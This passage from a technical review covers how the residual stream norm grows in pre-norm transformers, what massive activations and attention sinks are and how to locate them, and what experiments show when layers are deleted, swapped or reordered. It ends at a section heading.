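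Both groups interpret negative cosines as erasing. The measure is coarse because it compares an update with the whole stream. An update that erases one feature while strengthening another can have a cosine of zero. Even so, layers oppose the stream through much of the first half of a model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training avoids erasing. Overshadowing may still explain part of the growth, since a layer can lengthen the stream while opposing it. For example, with r = 0.4 and a cosine of −0.1, the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.04.

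*LayerRoPE* proposes a different purpose for the growth, interpreting it and the learned gains together as a code for depth that would let each layer respond to its position in the stack. A result from Li and colleagues also suggests that the growth is useful. They added a normalization after the embedding of their pre-norm model, which raised the low starting norm and flattened the profile of the early layers, and perplexity got worse by 0.4. This result concerns only the steep rise at the bottom of the stack, though, and the extra normalization may have effects other than flattening.

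### The square-root account

The residual stream's norm can also grow when the updates stay the same size, because the squared lengths of independent updates add. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider L independent updates of length 1, whose sum has a norm of about √L. Figliolia and Millidge also count a starting state of length 1, which gives a norm of √(1 + l) after l layers, so layer l multiplies the norm by √(1 + 1/l). This factor falls from 1.41 at the first layer to 1.05 at the tenth and 1.01 at the fiftieth.

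The square-root formula fits untrained pre-norm models, for which Xiong and colleagues derived that the squared norm grows linearly with depth. It does not fit GPT-2 XL, where the norm grows by a factor of 4.9 from layer 5 to layer 41 and the formula gives 2.6. At layer 41, the formula gives growth of 1.2% per layer, about a quarter of the measured rate.

Franke and colleagues point out that after L such updates, a layer needs an output of length about √L to change the stream substantially. If layers do lengthen their updates, however, the sum no longer grows as √L. Suppose that every update is at a right angle to the stream and has the same relative size r. Each layer then multiplies the norm by √(1 + r²), or 1.044 for r = 0.3, so the norm grows exponentially with depth. For updates at right angles, then, update length stays constant with depth in the square-root account, while relative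 update size stays constant in the exponential account.

Training can push a layer towards longer or shorter updates. A layer whose update is short relative to the stream has little influence on the output, which favours longer updates. Weight decay, which continually shrinks weights towards zero, favours shorter ones. Csordás and colleagues and Figliolia and Millidge expect later layers' updates to fall behind the stream's growth for this reason. But developers often exempt the normalization gains from weight decay, so a layer can lengthen its updates through its gain without being penalized. Franke and colleagues consider this the likely source of the norm growth. The steadily rising MLP gains of Llama 2 7B fit that explanation, and norms also grow exponentially in models trained with a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1, such as Meta's OPT.

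The assumption that layers' updates are independent is also weak. Gahtan and colleagues compared the states at different layers of 16 models, using 10,000 text passages for each. They summarized the similarities in a single number, which would be just under 2 if the layers' updates were uncorrelated. In 15 of the models, it was roughly 20% to 44% lower. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below the reference value once they excluded the first token or normalized each token. Correlations between the updates largely explained the gap, while differences in their size did not.

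That rules out independent updates, but it doesn't establish how long their sum is. The similarity measure ignores rotations, so two layers can count as highly similar even if their updates are at right angles. Finding the length of the sum requires measuring the cosine between the update and the stream.

### Measurements in newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, tracked the variance of the residual stream's coordinates during training. This variance is proportional to the squared norm when the coordinates' mean is near zero. In an untrained pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters, the variance grew linearly with depth, consistent with the square-root account of norm growth. By 6.3 billion tokens of training, the growth with depth had become exponential. Models of other sizes behaved the same way.

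*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* also proves an exponential upper limit on growth. A pre-norm model's final state, averaged over its coordinates, is at most proportional to (1 + C)^D, where D is the number of layers and C depends on the weight decay. An actual model can stay far below this limit. Because the layers' inputs all have the same length, the norm could grow at most linearly if a single cap on update length applied to every layer. Exponential growth therefore requires updates that keep getting longer with depth.

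For numerical rates, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives figures for three models. The table adds GPT-2 XL for comparison.

| Model | Growth factor per layer | Total growth over the range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.045 | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.077 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 1.326 | 4.4 |

The Qwen3 figure of 1.326 per layer can't hold for the whole stack. At that rate, the residual norm would be 4.4 times as large after just over five layers and more than 20,000 times as large after all 36. A few layers with very strong growth may dominate such an average, so the complete curve is more useful than a single factor.

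Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the residual stream grows quickly while the sublayer outputs grow more slowly. The relative update size is fairly constant in the first half of the stack, drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions have the same profile. The first half therefore resembles the exponential account, and the second half is closer to the square-root account, in which updates grow more slowly than the stream. These results come from ten school math problems from GSM8K, so the details might differ for other kinds of text.

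The drop coincides with the change in the sign of the cosines. The two have opposite effects on the norm, so the stream can grow faster where the layers change it less. For example, using invented values, an update with r = 0.3 and a cosine of −0.1 lengthens the stream by 1.5%, while one with r = 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 lengthens it by 2.5%.

The relative update size stays more stable in the later layers of Qwen 3 than in those of Llama, particularly in the 14B Qwen model. In the 32B model, all layers contribute, and the late ones matter more than the early ones. Weak late layers like Llama's, part of what researchers call the curse of depth, are therefore common in pre-norm models but not universal.

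Figliolia and Millidge removed the part of each update that is parallel to the residual stream and controlled the length of the rest. In an 18-layer model, the standard version's norms were up to about 120 times larger than the modified version's. They had first tried multiplying each update by the current norm and keeping the parallel part, but small increases in the norm compounded from layer to layer, and training became unstable.

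An output norm changes the profile because it fixes the length of each update before the addition. Kim and colleagues reason that if every update has the same variance β, then

Var(xₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(xₗ) + β

so the variance grows about linearly and the norm roughly as a square root. Their experiments agree, with growth that was linear or at least slower than exponential. The formula holds only if the output gains are similar at all depths, and in Gemma 2 9B those of the MLPs rise, so its norm should grow faster than a square root.

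The initial gains can also limit growth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with norms on both sides of each sublayer and output gains that start at 1/√L for L layers. Each update then has a squared length of d/L. With two sublayers per layer, if the updates were orthogonal and simply added together, their total squared length would be 2d regardless of the number of layers. Beam also weights the old stream and the new update at each addition, so an estimate of its norm growth has to include those weights.

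### The relative update size of a moved layer

Suppose a layer received a stream of length N during training and wrote an update of length U, so that its relative update size was r = U/N. At its new position the stream has length N′. If the layer still writes an update of length U, its new relative size is

r′ = U/N′ = r · N/N′

If the residual norm grows by a constant factor g per layer, it is smaller by a factor of g^k k layers earlier. Moving a layer k positions earlier therefore multiplies its relative update size by g^k, and moving it k positions later divides it by g^k.

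The residual norm in GPT-2 XL grows by 4.5% per layer, so it roughly triples over 25 layers (1.045²⁵ ≈ 3). If a layer's update is 6% as long as its stream, moving the layer 25 positions earlier, for instance from 35 to 10, makes the update about 18% as long as the stream at the new position. Moving it 25 positions later makes the update about 2% as long.

The effect on the stream also depends on the update's cosine with the stream. A 6% update lengthens the stream by 4.5% only if that cosine is about 0.74. In the layer's trained position, this update turns the stream by about 2.2°. With the same cosine, it would turn the stream by 6.1° in the early position and 0.8° in the late one. The early move would also lengthen the stream by 14% instead of 4.5%.

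The factor g^k depends strongly on both the growth and the distance:

| Growth per layer | 1 position | 5 positions | 10 positions | 25 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| 1.045 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 3.01 |
| 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 6.85 |

Swapping two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL changes each layer's relative update size by less than 5%, so if the swap damages the model, scale is probably not the reason. Skipping five layers makes the residual norm about 20% smaller than the next layer normally receives, which raises that layer's relative update size by 25%. The mismatch shrinks as later layers add their own updates.

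For long moves and reversals, g^k describes only the first moved layer's update. If layers 5 to 41 of GPT-2 XL ran in reverse order, layer 41 would come first and write an update nearly five times its usual relative size. The residual norm would then be larger than normal for the layers that follow, so the norms from the original model would no longer apply and later updates would need a new measurement.

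### When the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that the norm grows steadily and that the update keeps its length. Replacing g^k with the actual ratio of N and N′, read from the measured curve, removes the first assumption, so the calculation also works where the norm flattens, jumps or shrinks. This method is better for the first and last layers and for any model whose curve is not straight on a logarithmic axis. A fitted growth factor can be misleading even when it looks accurate, because small errors compound across layers. For Gemma 2 2B, *Intrinsic Structure* obtained a per-layer factor of 1.107 from a fitted model of the stream, within 3% of the measured 1.077, but over ten layers these give factors of 2.8 and 2.1.

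Medians also don't show how tokens differ. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a layer learns to match the length of its updates to the typical norm at its depth, so even in its original position, an update of the same length is relatively large for some tokens and small for others. When the layer is moved, this relative size has the same spread around a new average. For the first token, it may be completely different.

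The second assumption holds to the extent that the update depends on the direction of the stream and the new direction is familiar. Scale invariance, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also describes for pre-norm models, accounts for the difference in length between the two positions but not for a difference in direction. The random inputs to GPT-2 XL suggest that an unfamiliar direction might make an update several times longer, an error as large as the scale mismatch from a 25-layer move. Real states from another layer are much closer to the layer's usual inputs than random vectors are, so the actual error is probably smaller.

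The direction seems to matter more in some parts of a model than in others. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the updates of later layers changed considerably, but skipping a layer in the second half changed them much less. An update is therefore more likely to keep its trained length when all the altered layers are in the second half.

With an output norm, the output gain largely fixes the length of the update even for unfamiliar inputs, so the second assumption is safer than in plain pre-norm. The first assumption, steady exponential growth, is less likely to hold, so the measured ratio N/N′ has to replace g^k. In a post-norm model, g^k doesn't apply because normalization resets the stream after every sublayer.

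A single run of the altered model can test the estimate by measuring the length of the moved layer's update in its new position. Dividing that length by the trained length gives a ratio of 1 if the assumption holds. For a pre-norm attention sublayer, only the direction of its inputs can make the ratio differ from 1, but for the MLP, scale can also affect the ratio indirectly.

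## Finding outlier dimensions and attention sinks before choosing layers

A median over tokens hides outliers, such as a first token with a massive activation. In many pre-norm models, only one or two early layers write these values, which can reach the hundreds or thousands. Anyone planning layer surgery needs to find the layers that write and cancel these values before deciding which layers to alter.

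### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is much larger than the others across many tokens. It therefore affects the normalization of nearly every token, while a massive activation affects that of only one or two, usually including the first.

Outlier dimensions have been studied longer than attention sinks. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that zeroing these dimensions disrupts BERT and that they distort measures of similarity between hidden states. It also reports that their growth during training depends on token frequency, and that they are the main obstacle to storing a model's numbers at low precision.

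Two of Vemula's measures can be used together to distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. The fixed-dimension ratio takes each coordinate's mean absolute value over all tokens and divides the largest mean by the median one. The start-token concentration divides the top coordinate's magnitude at the first token by its mean magnitude over all tokens. Suppose every value in a 100-token text is 1, except that one coordinate reaches 1,000 at the first token. That coordinate's mean is about 11, so the fixed-dimension ratio is about 11 and the concentration is about 91. A coordinate with the value 11 at every token would give the same ratio but a concentration of 1. In a standard model with 290 million parameters, Vemula measured a ratio of 28.3 and a concentration of 1.01. Vemula calls this a massive activation, but by these measures it is an outlier dimension.

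Absolute thresholds are less useful. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that a common definition from 2024 requires a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median, but small models show the same pattern at lower values. The paper instead uses the layer where the ratio of the largest value to the median is greatest. It also shows that the affected coordinates depend on the random seed. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in seed shared none of their top three coordinates. A list of coordinates is therefore valid only for the model it came from, though within a trained model the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated texts.

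### Step-up and step-down layers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed massive activations through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. The affected tokens have ordinary values until one or two early sublayers add extreme values to a few coordinates. The extreme values persist because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and the sublayers that follow change those coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the top, one or a few sublayers cancel the extreme values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The layers that write the massive activation are called step-up layers, and those that cancel it are called step-down layers.

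Sun and colleagues number attention and MLP sublayers separately. Converted to whole layers, their results for four Qwen models are:

| Model | Layers | Step-up | Step-down | Layers in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 | 6–26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 | 6–44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 | 8–34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 8–39 |

In the Llama models, the step-down also comes within the last two layers, in layer 31 of 32 for Llama 2 7B, layers 39 and 40 of 40 for Llama 2 13B, and the last layer for Llama 3 8B.

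All the step-up sublayers in the table are MLPs. The MLPs of these models compute two projections of their input and multiply them together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate k in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the output is approximately

λₖ (s · x̃)² = λₖ d cos²θ

where x̃ is the normalized input of length √d, s is a direction of length 1, θ is the angle between the two, and λₖ is a large number that depends on the weights. All affected coordinates share nearly the same s. They therefore rise together and keep fixed proportions, and tokens whose states point elsewhere get almost nothing. At a cosine of 0.05, the output is 1/400 of what it would be at full alignment.

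The first token reaches that direction because it can attend only to itself. Whatever text follows, its attention update is a fixed linear function of its own state that turns the state towards s. In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first. Some periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and end up in the same direction.

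Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the emergence to one layer's MLP and the normalization before it. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7 for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The gain at that layer enlarges the first token's input far more than the other tokens' inputs, and the MLP then amplifies the result. The layer they identify matches the first step-up layer in the table for both Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, although Sun and colleagues find a second contributor in Qwen2.5 7B.

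The sources disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for the base model and layer 7 for the instruction-tuned one, whereas Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's relative norm already peaks in layer 2. The two groups measure different things, which may explain the gap, but a published layer number still needs checking on the model in use. The process also involves more than a single layer, because the layers below the one or two that write the extreme value have to turn the first token's state towards s.

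### How an extreme value becomes an attention sink

Suppose the first token's state has 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 1,000. The mean square is (4,096 + 1,000,000)/4,097, or about 245, so the root mean square is about 15.7. With gains of one, RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.06 and the large one to about 64. The large coordinate is then almost at its maximum, because the normalized vector has a fixed length of √4,097, or about 64. Doubling the extreme value to 2,000 would leave the large coordinate at about 64 after normalization and shrink the others to about 0.03.

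Normalization therefore makes different tokens look alike. Suppose two tokens share the extreme value of 1,000 and their remaining coordinates are orthogonal. The shared value reduces the angle between the states the next layer receives from 90° to about 5°. Sun and colleagues observed this effect in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between affected tokens approaches 1 after the step-up.

An attention head can use such a near-constant vector as a default target. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. Because the first token's vector is nearly constant, its key is nearly the same in every text. If the head's queries usually point towards that key, the first token gets a high score whatever the text is about and becomes an attention sink, a token that receives much attention though it carries little content.

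For example, suppose the first token scores 6 and 100 other tokens score 0. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives the first token e⁶/(e⁶ + 100), or about 80%. The head then outputs mostly the first token's value vector, which is nearly constant too, so its update works like a fixed bias. If another token becomes relevant and scores 10, it receives 98% of the attention and the sink's share falls to about 2%. The head can therefore switch between a default output and a specific one if the first token's score is stable.

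### How much a trained model depends on the extreme values

Researchers still dispute whether massive activations are necessary. The strongest evidence that they are not comes from training models without them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The standard pre-norm version had a largest activation of 3,818. Adding output norms reduced it to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. The sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). Another variant kept the output norms but normalized only the queries and keys on the input side. Its largest activation was 92 and its sink ratio was 42.0%, which shows that models can form sinks without massive activations.

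Vemula reached a different conclusion after giving small models a second, protected stream and having them predict the next token only from it. An outlier still formed in the protected stream, which is evidence against the idea that massive activations are a workaround for a stream with too many uses. Its start-token concentration was 3.4, and rose to 4.7 under stronger pressure to write sparsely into the stream. The outlier was smaller than in the standard model, and perplexity was no better or worse. The experiment therefore shows that such features tend to form, but it doesn't show that a model would be worse without them.

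The dispute matters less for surgery than it seems. A model trained without massive activations can learn another way to form attention sinks, but frozen weights can't adapt, so the relevant experiments are those that remove the extreme values from a trained model.

In the clearest of these, Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to either zero or their layer median at every boundary between layers. A control run clamped three random coordinates instead. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, while attention from each token to itself and to the one before it barely changed. The freed attention spread over the rest of the text, and the entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats, equivalent to dividing attention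 equally among 47 tokens instead of four.

The same intervention left the sinks of GPT-2 and Pythia-410m in place. The first token's share of attention rose from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia. Yet the loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The highest of these losses is worse than chance, since guessing uniformly among the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8.

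The timing also differs between models. Li compared the layer where the first token's largest value jumps most with the layer where attention to the first token jumps most. The massive activation came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. It never came after the sink, which fits the idea that massive activations help create sinks. But the clamping result shows that in GPT-2 and Pythia the sink doesn't need those three coordinates.

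Li attributes the contrast to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and applies its rotary position encoding to every attention coordinate, while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't establish that architecture is the cause. Li's practical advice, that models with LayerNorm have no comparably fragile coordinates, is hard to reconcile with the losses, which were catastrophic in every model. The clamp also affected all tokens, so it removed whatever those coordinates carry at ordinary tokens, and the random coordinates were not matched for size. The experiment used only eight texts. It is good evidence that the sink in Llama-3-8B depends on a few coordinates, but weaker evidence about how much of the damage comes from losing the sink.

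Shi and colleagues tried a narrower intervention on a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. In layers after the massive activation had emerged, they zeroed coordinates only in the first token's input to attention. Masking the coordinates with the largest values cut accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is chance level. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 29.1%. Masking the coordinates with the largest gains raised the scores slightly, to 81.0% and 87.5%. Random masks reduced PIQA accuracy to 56.0%, perhaps because they sometimes hit one of the few extreme coordinates. Because the intervention changed only the first token, it shows more directly than the clamp that the later layers of a trained model can depend on that token's extreme values.

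### First-token norms and output norms

A simple indicator of massive activations is the first token's norm divided by the norm of the other tokens. Gahtan and colleagues report the highest value of this ratio across all layers for 16 models, including these:

| Model | Normalization | Highest ratio | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-norm | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | Pre-norm | 203 | 2 |
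| Pythia 410M | Pre-norm | 42 | 9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Pre-norm | 25 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Input and output norm | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | Pre-norm | 3.4–5.7 | 7–22 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Output norm alone | 2.7 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Output norm alone | 1.5 | 1 |

At a ratio of 310, later layers can hardly change the first token's state. An update as long as an ordinary state would turn it by only about 0.2°, whereas the same update could turn it by 34° at a ratio of 1.5.

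The models with output norms have low ratios, plausibly because the norm limits how much one sublayer can add to a coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates and output gains of one, no update can be longer than 64, so a single sublayer cannot write a value of 1,000. The largest activation in the output-norm model that Sun and colleagues trained was 520, which would take an output gain of more than 8 at that coordinate or contributions from several sublayers.

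Controlled comparisons support this explanation. Gahtan and colleagues briefly trained 270-million-parameter models based on Gemma 3, using three random seeds per version. The highest first-token ratio was 1.48 with output norms and 5.50 without them. Together with the drop from 3,818 to 520 in the 7-billion-parameter models, this suggests that output norms limit massive activations, rather than just being common in models without such activations.

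A low ratio doesn't imply output normalization, because the Qwen3.5 models are pre-norm and still have lower ratios than Gemma 3. It also doesn't rule out sinks, since the output-norm model of Sun and colleagues had about as many as the pre-norm one. Looking only for extreme values in OLMo 2 could therefore miss the layers the sinks depend on, so attention to the first token needs to be measured separately.

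### Hazards for layer surgery

Few of the experiments above altered a whole layer, so most of the claims below are inferred from the mechanism. The calculations use the example state, with an extreme value of 1,000.

Removing a step-up layer should leave the later layers without a massive activation. The first token's ordinary coordinates would then be about 16 times larger after normalization, and heads that use the near-constant key would lose their default target. The closest measured equivalent is the clamping of Llama-3-8B, where the sink almost disappeared. Shi and colleagues ran a more direct but partial test, removing only the MLP from the layer where massive activations emerge. The first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, but they faded in later layers, so other layers can partly compensate for the missing MLP, but not through the whole stack. Removing only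 the normalization before that MLP left a much smaller massive activation throughout the stack. They report no accuracy for either version and did not test removing the layer's attention as well.

Removing a layer below the step-up could weaken the massive activation by leaving the first token's state less aligned with s. Halving the cosine between them would reduce the extreme value to a quarter, from 1,000 to 250. After normalization, however, the large coordinate would fall only from 64 to 62, though the ordinary ones would rise from 0.06 to 0.25. A moderate loss of alignment should therefore be tolerable, but not a near-complete one. This reasoning is untested and assumes that the step-up layer responds in the same way to the altered state.

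When a step-up layer runs twice, its second pass reads the near-constant vector that its first pass produced. If that vector has only a small component along s, the layer adds almost nothing and the massive activation stays as it was. If the vector points along s, the layer writes a second extreme value. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 would barely affect most later layers, as the example showed. But the step-down layers would read nearly the same normalized input as before, so they would still subtract only about 1,000 and leave the other 1,000 in the stream. Both outcomes are conjectures, but one run with the layer repeated would show which occurs.

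If a step-down layer is missing, the extreme value reaches the final normalization, which shrinks everything else in the token's state. The prediction at that token would then be nearly the same in every text. Removing only one of several step-down layers may not be much safer, since a remainder of 250 still dominates the state. In Llama 3 8B, the step-down happens in the last MLP, and no attention sublayer follows it, so the leftover value can't affect other tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a ruined prediction at the first token would barely change the average loss. Damage could be more common after periods and newlines in models where those tokens also have massive activations. This hazard is also inferred from the mechanism and has not been tested. Checking it requires measuring the loss at the affected tokens separately from the average.

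Moving a layer across the step-up point gives it an unfamiliar input in either direction. A middle layer moved below the step-up receives a first token without the extreme value, so its heads lose their default target. A layer moved from below into the middle receives a value of 64 at a coordinate where its gain and weights have only ever received small values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that the normalization gain of the largest coordinate is about as suppressed as those of the other large coordinates. As an invented example, suppose middle layers have a gain of 0.02 at the largest coordinate and the moved layer has a gain of 1. The moved layer's matrices would receive 64 there instead of the usual 1.3. Rescaling the incoming state couldn't correct this, though no experiment cited here isolates the effect.

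Moving the step-up layer combines these problems. If it moves later, the layers it jumped over run without a massive activation. If it moves earlier, the first token may not yet point along s, and the layer then won't write the massive activation. Reversing the middle of a stack avoids these problems only if the reversed stretch begins after the last step-up layer and ends before the first step-down layer. The same limits apply to a repeated block. In Qwen3 8B, repeating layers 5 to 10 would send the massive activation back into layers 5 and 6, which precede the step-up, but repeating layers 12 to 17 would not.

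The first layers are fragile in removal tests for reasons besides the attention sink, so a bad result after altering one doesn't prove that the sink is responsible. Comparing attention to the first token before and after the change helps distinguish the sink from other causes.

### Locating the layers

The search needs a few dozen varied texts and one run of the unaltered model on each. Each text should begin as it would in normal use. Llama's tokenizer adds a start marker by default, while Qwen3-4B has no such marker and develops its massive activation on whatever token comes first.

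Massive activations last through most of the stack, so the largest value in the middle layer identifies both the token and the coordinate. Tracing that coordinate through all layers then shows which ones write it and which cancel it:

```
# states: layer x token x coordinate, beginning with the embeddings
states = torch.stack(states).float()
mid = states.shape[0] // 2
token, coord = divmod(states[mid].abs().argmax().item(), states.shape[2])
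value = states[:, token, coord]
written = value[1:] - value[:-1]    # written[0] belongs to layer 1
```

A step-up layer appears as a large entry in `written` near the start, and a step-down layer as a large entry of the opposite sign near the end. If the largest value is at an ordinary token, or similar at every token, the coordinate is an outlier dimension instead. Repeating the trace for the next few coordinates at the same token shows whether they rise together. Saving the stream after attention as well as after the MLP shows which sublayer produced each large entry.

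For Llama-style models, Hugging Face's Transformers library stores the last hidden state after the final normalization, which shrinks extreme values and can look exactly like a step-down layer. A hook on the last layer avoids this by capturing the state before normalization. Shi and colleagues also report that massive activations reappear at the first token within the last two layers, but they don't establish why. The step-down layers may cause this by adding large values of opposite sign, so it is worth recording signs as well as magnitudes.

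The weights offer an independent check for models with gated MLPs. For coordinate k, Sun and colleagues combine the three MLP matrices into

Uₖ = Σᵢ W_down[k, i] · gᵢuᵢᵀ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the i-th rows of the MLP's two input matrices, each multiplied by the normalization's gain. In Llama 2 7B, the norm of Uₖ is exceptionally large only for the coordinates with massive activations, and only in the step-up and step-down layers. Calculating it for the few coordinates found in the trace, in every layer, requires no text at all. It can also expose a layer that is able to write an extreme value but didn't do so on the chosen texts.

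Averaging the attention from later tokens to the first token, separately for each head and layer, shows where the sinks are. This average may jump only after the step-up layer, as in GPT-2 and Pythia, in which case the layers in between also need protection. The sink isn't always the first token, so any period or newline with a massive activation needs the same measurement.

The protected layers are the step-up and step-down layers, those below the step-up, and any between the step-up and the jump in attention. After each change, rerunning the trace shows whether the extreme value still appears at its usual size, whether the last layers still cancel it, and whether the first token still receives its usual share of attention.

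## Removing, swapping and reordering layers in pre-norm and post-norm models

A large language model usually loses little when it skips one of its middle layers. This is commonly attributed to pre-norm, which gives a state from the wrong depth the right size before it reaches the weights. Experiments don't clearly show that pre-norm models tolerate surgery about equally well or that post-norm models tolerate it badly, as we would expect if pre-norm were the main reason.

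### Deleting and swapping single layers

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B, a pre-norm model, in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, its training corpus. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other raised the perplexity almost imperceptibly. The experiment repeated a 2016 test on ResNets, image-recognition networks with residual connections. ResNets also kept working when single layers were removed, with the first again the most important, while image networks without residual connections did not. This contrast suggests that the tolerance comes from the residual connection, which post-norm transformers also have.

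The same paper suggests why removing a layer does so little harm. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, the update pointed against the gradient of the loss at least 95% of the time, so it moved the state towards a better prediction. Each layer seems to refine a prediction that earlier layers have formed, so removing one still leaves the model with the rougher version.

The result is surprising given the outlier dimensions. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of the larger Pythia 12B introduces two of them. If a layer after the first also introduces outlier dimensions in the 6.9B model, skipping it barely affected the average loss, even though clamping a few extreme coordinates of Pythia-410m was catastrophic. In that case, either other layers made up for the missing one, or the 6.9B model depends less on its outliers than Pythia-410m does.

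Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the test to four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers and added swaps of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens from the Pile, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and deeper models kept more. Altering the first layer was again catastrophic, and the model spread its probability over many tokens. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Without it, the later layers receive states that contain no information about neighbouring tokens and are unlike any they received in training.

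The two studies differ on the last layer. Belrose and colleagues skipped it in Pythia 6.9B with little effect, but Lad and colleagues report that removing or moving it breaks a model. In their experiments, swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but fairly harmless in GPT-2. They suspect that layers at both ends of the stack are sensitive because they make the largest changes, and MLP output norms did peak in the final layers of all 11 models they measured.

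### Why a swap does less harm than a deletion

In the middle of the stack, Lad and colleagues found that swapping two neighbours does less harm than deleting one of them. A short calculation shows why this should hold in any residual network with small updates. Let h be the stream that reaches layer 3 of the six-layer example. After layers 3 and 4, the three versions of the model have these states:

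- intact: h + u₃(h) + u₄(h + u₃)
- swapped: h + u₄(h) + u₃(h + u₄)
- layer 3 skipped: h + u₄(h)

Skipping layer 3 removes its update, u₃, while swapping layers 3 and 4 keeps both updates but computes each from a slightly wrong input. Suppose each update is a fraction r of the stream's length and changes in proportion to the change in its input. Removing u₃ from the input of layer 4 then changes u₄ by a fraction r of its length, which is r² of the stream. The swap causes two such changes, so it alters the stream by at most about 2r², while the skip removes r. For r = 0.1, that is at most 2% against 10%. For r = 0.5, both figures are 50%, and the swap's advantage can disappear. This fits the sensitivity at the ends of the stack, where the updates are large.

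Proportional change is a crude assumption, because the output of a layer that processes what the previous layer has just written will change much more when that input is missing. The calculation also ignores the normalization of the stream in a post-norm model, which dilutes the first update one more time than the second. Swapping the two layers therefore also swaps how much their updates are diluted, but this matters only when the updates have large norms.

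### Skipping, reversing and shuffling blocks of Llama 2

Single-layer tests are weak evidence about larger changes. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered stretches of consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B, a pre-norm model with 32 layers. They centred each stretch on the middle of the stack and widened it step by step until it covered nearly all the layers. They scaled scores on each of five benchmarks so that random guessing was 0 and the intact model was 1, then took the median.

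Skipping the stretch, reversing it, shuffling it and running its layers in parallel all caused a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse. Shuffling did the least damage, followed by reversing, running in parallel and skipping. Replacing the whole stretch with copies of its centre layer was worse than skipping it. Sun and colleagues repeated the skipping test on the 13B and 70B versions and found similar curves when the same percentage of layers was skipped.

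Shuffling ten layers may do less damage than reversing them because a random order puts only half of the 45 pairs of layers in the wrong order on average, while reversing puts all of them in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues make a similar point. Running the ten layers in parallel gives every layer an input from the normal model, but it shrinks each update to a tenth. In that respect it resembles skipping the layers, which may be why it does worse than reversing them.

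Sun and colleagues attribute the tolerance to a shared representation. They found high cosine similarity between the states at different depths throughout the middle of the stack. In Llama 2 13B, the states fell into about four groups: the first layer, the next three, the long middle and the last one or two. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only the states' directions, and normalization can't correct differences in direction.

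A high cosine similarity can be misleading, however. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions dominated the comparison between layers. When they excluded those dimensions, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. They also trained a linear decoder for each layer to turn its state into a prediction. A decoder usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but did worse as the states became less similar (rank correlation −0.78). Such gradual change would make moving a layer a short distance safer than moving it far, even if every state had exactly the right norm.

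### Arithmetic and reasoning suffer most

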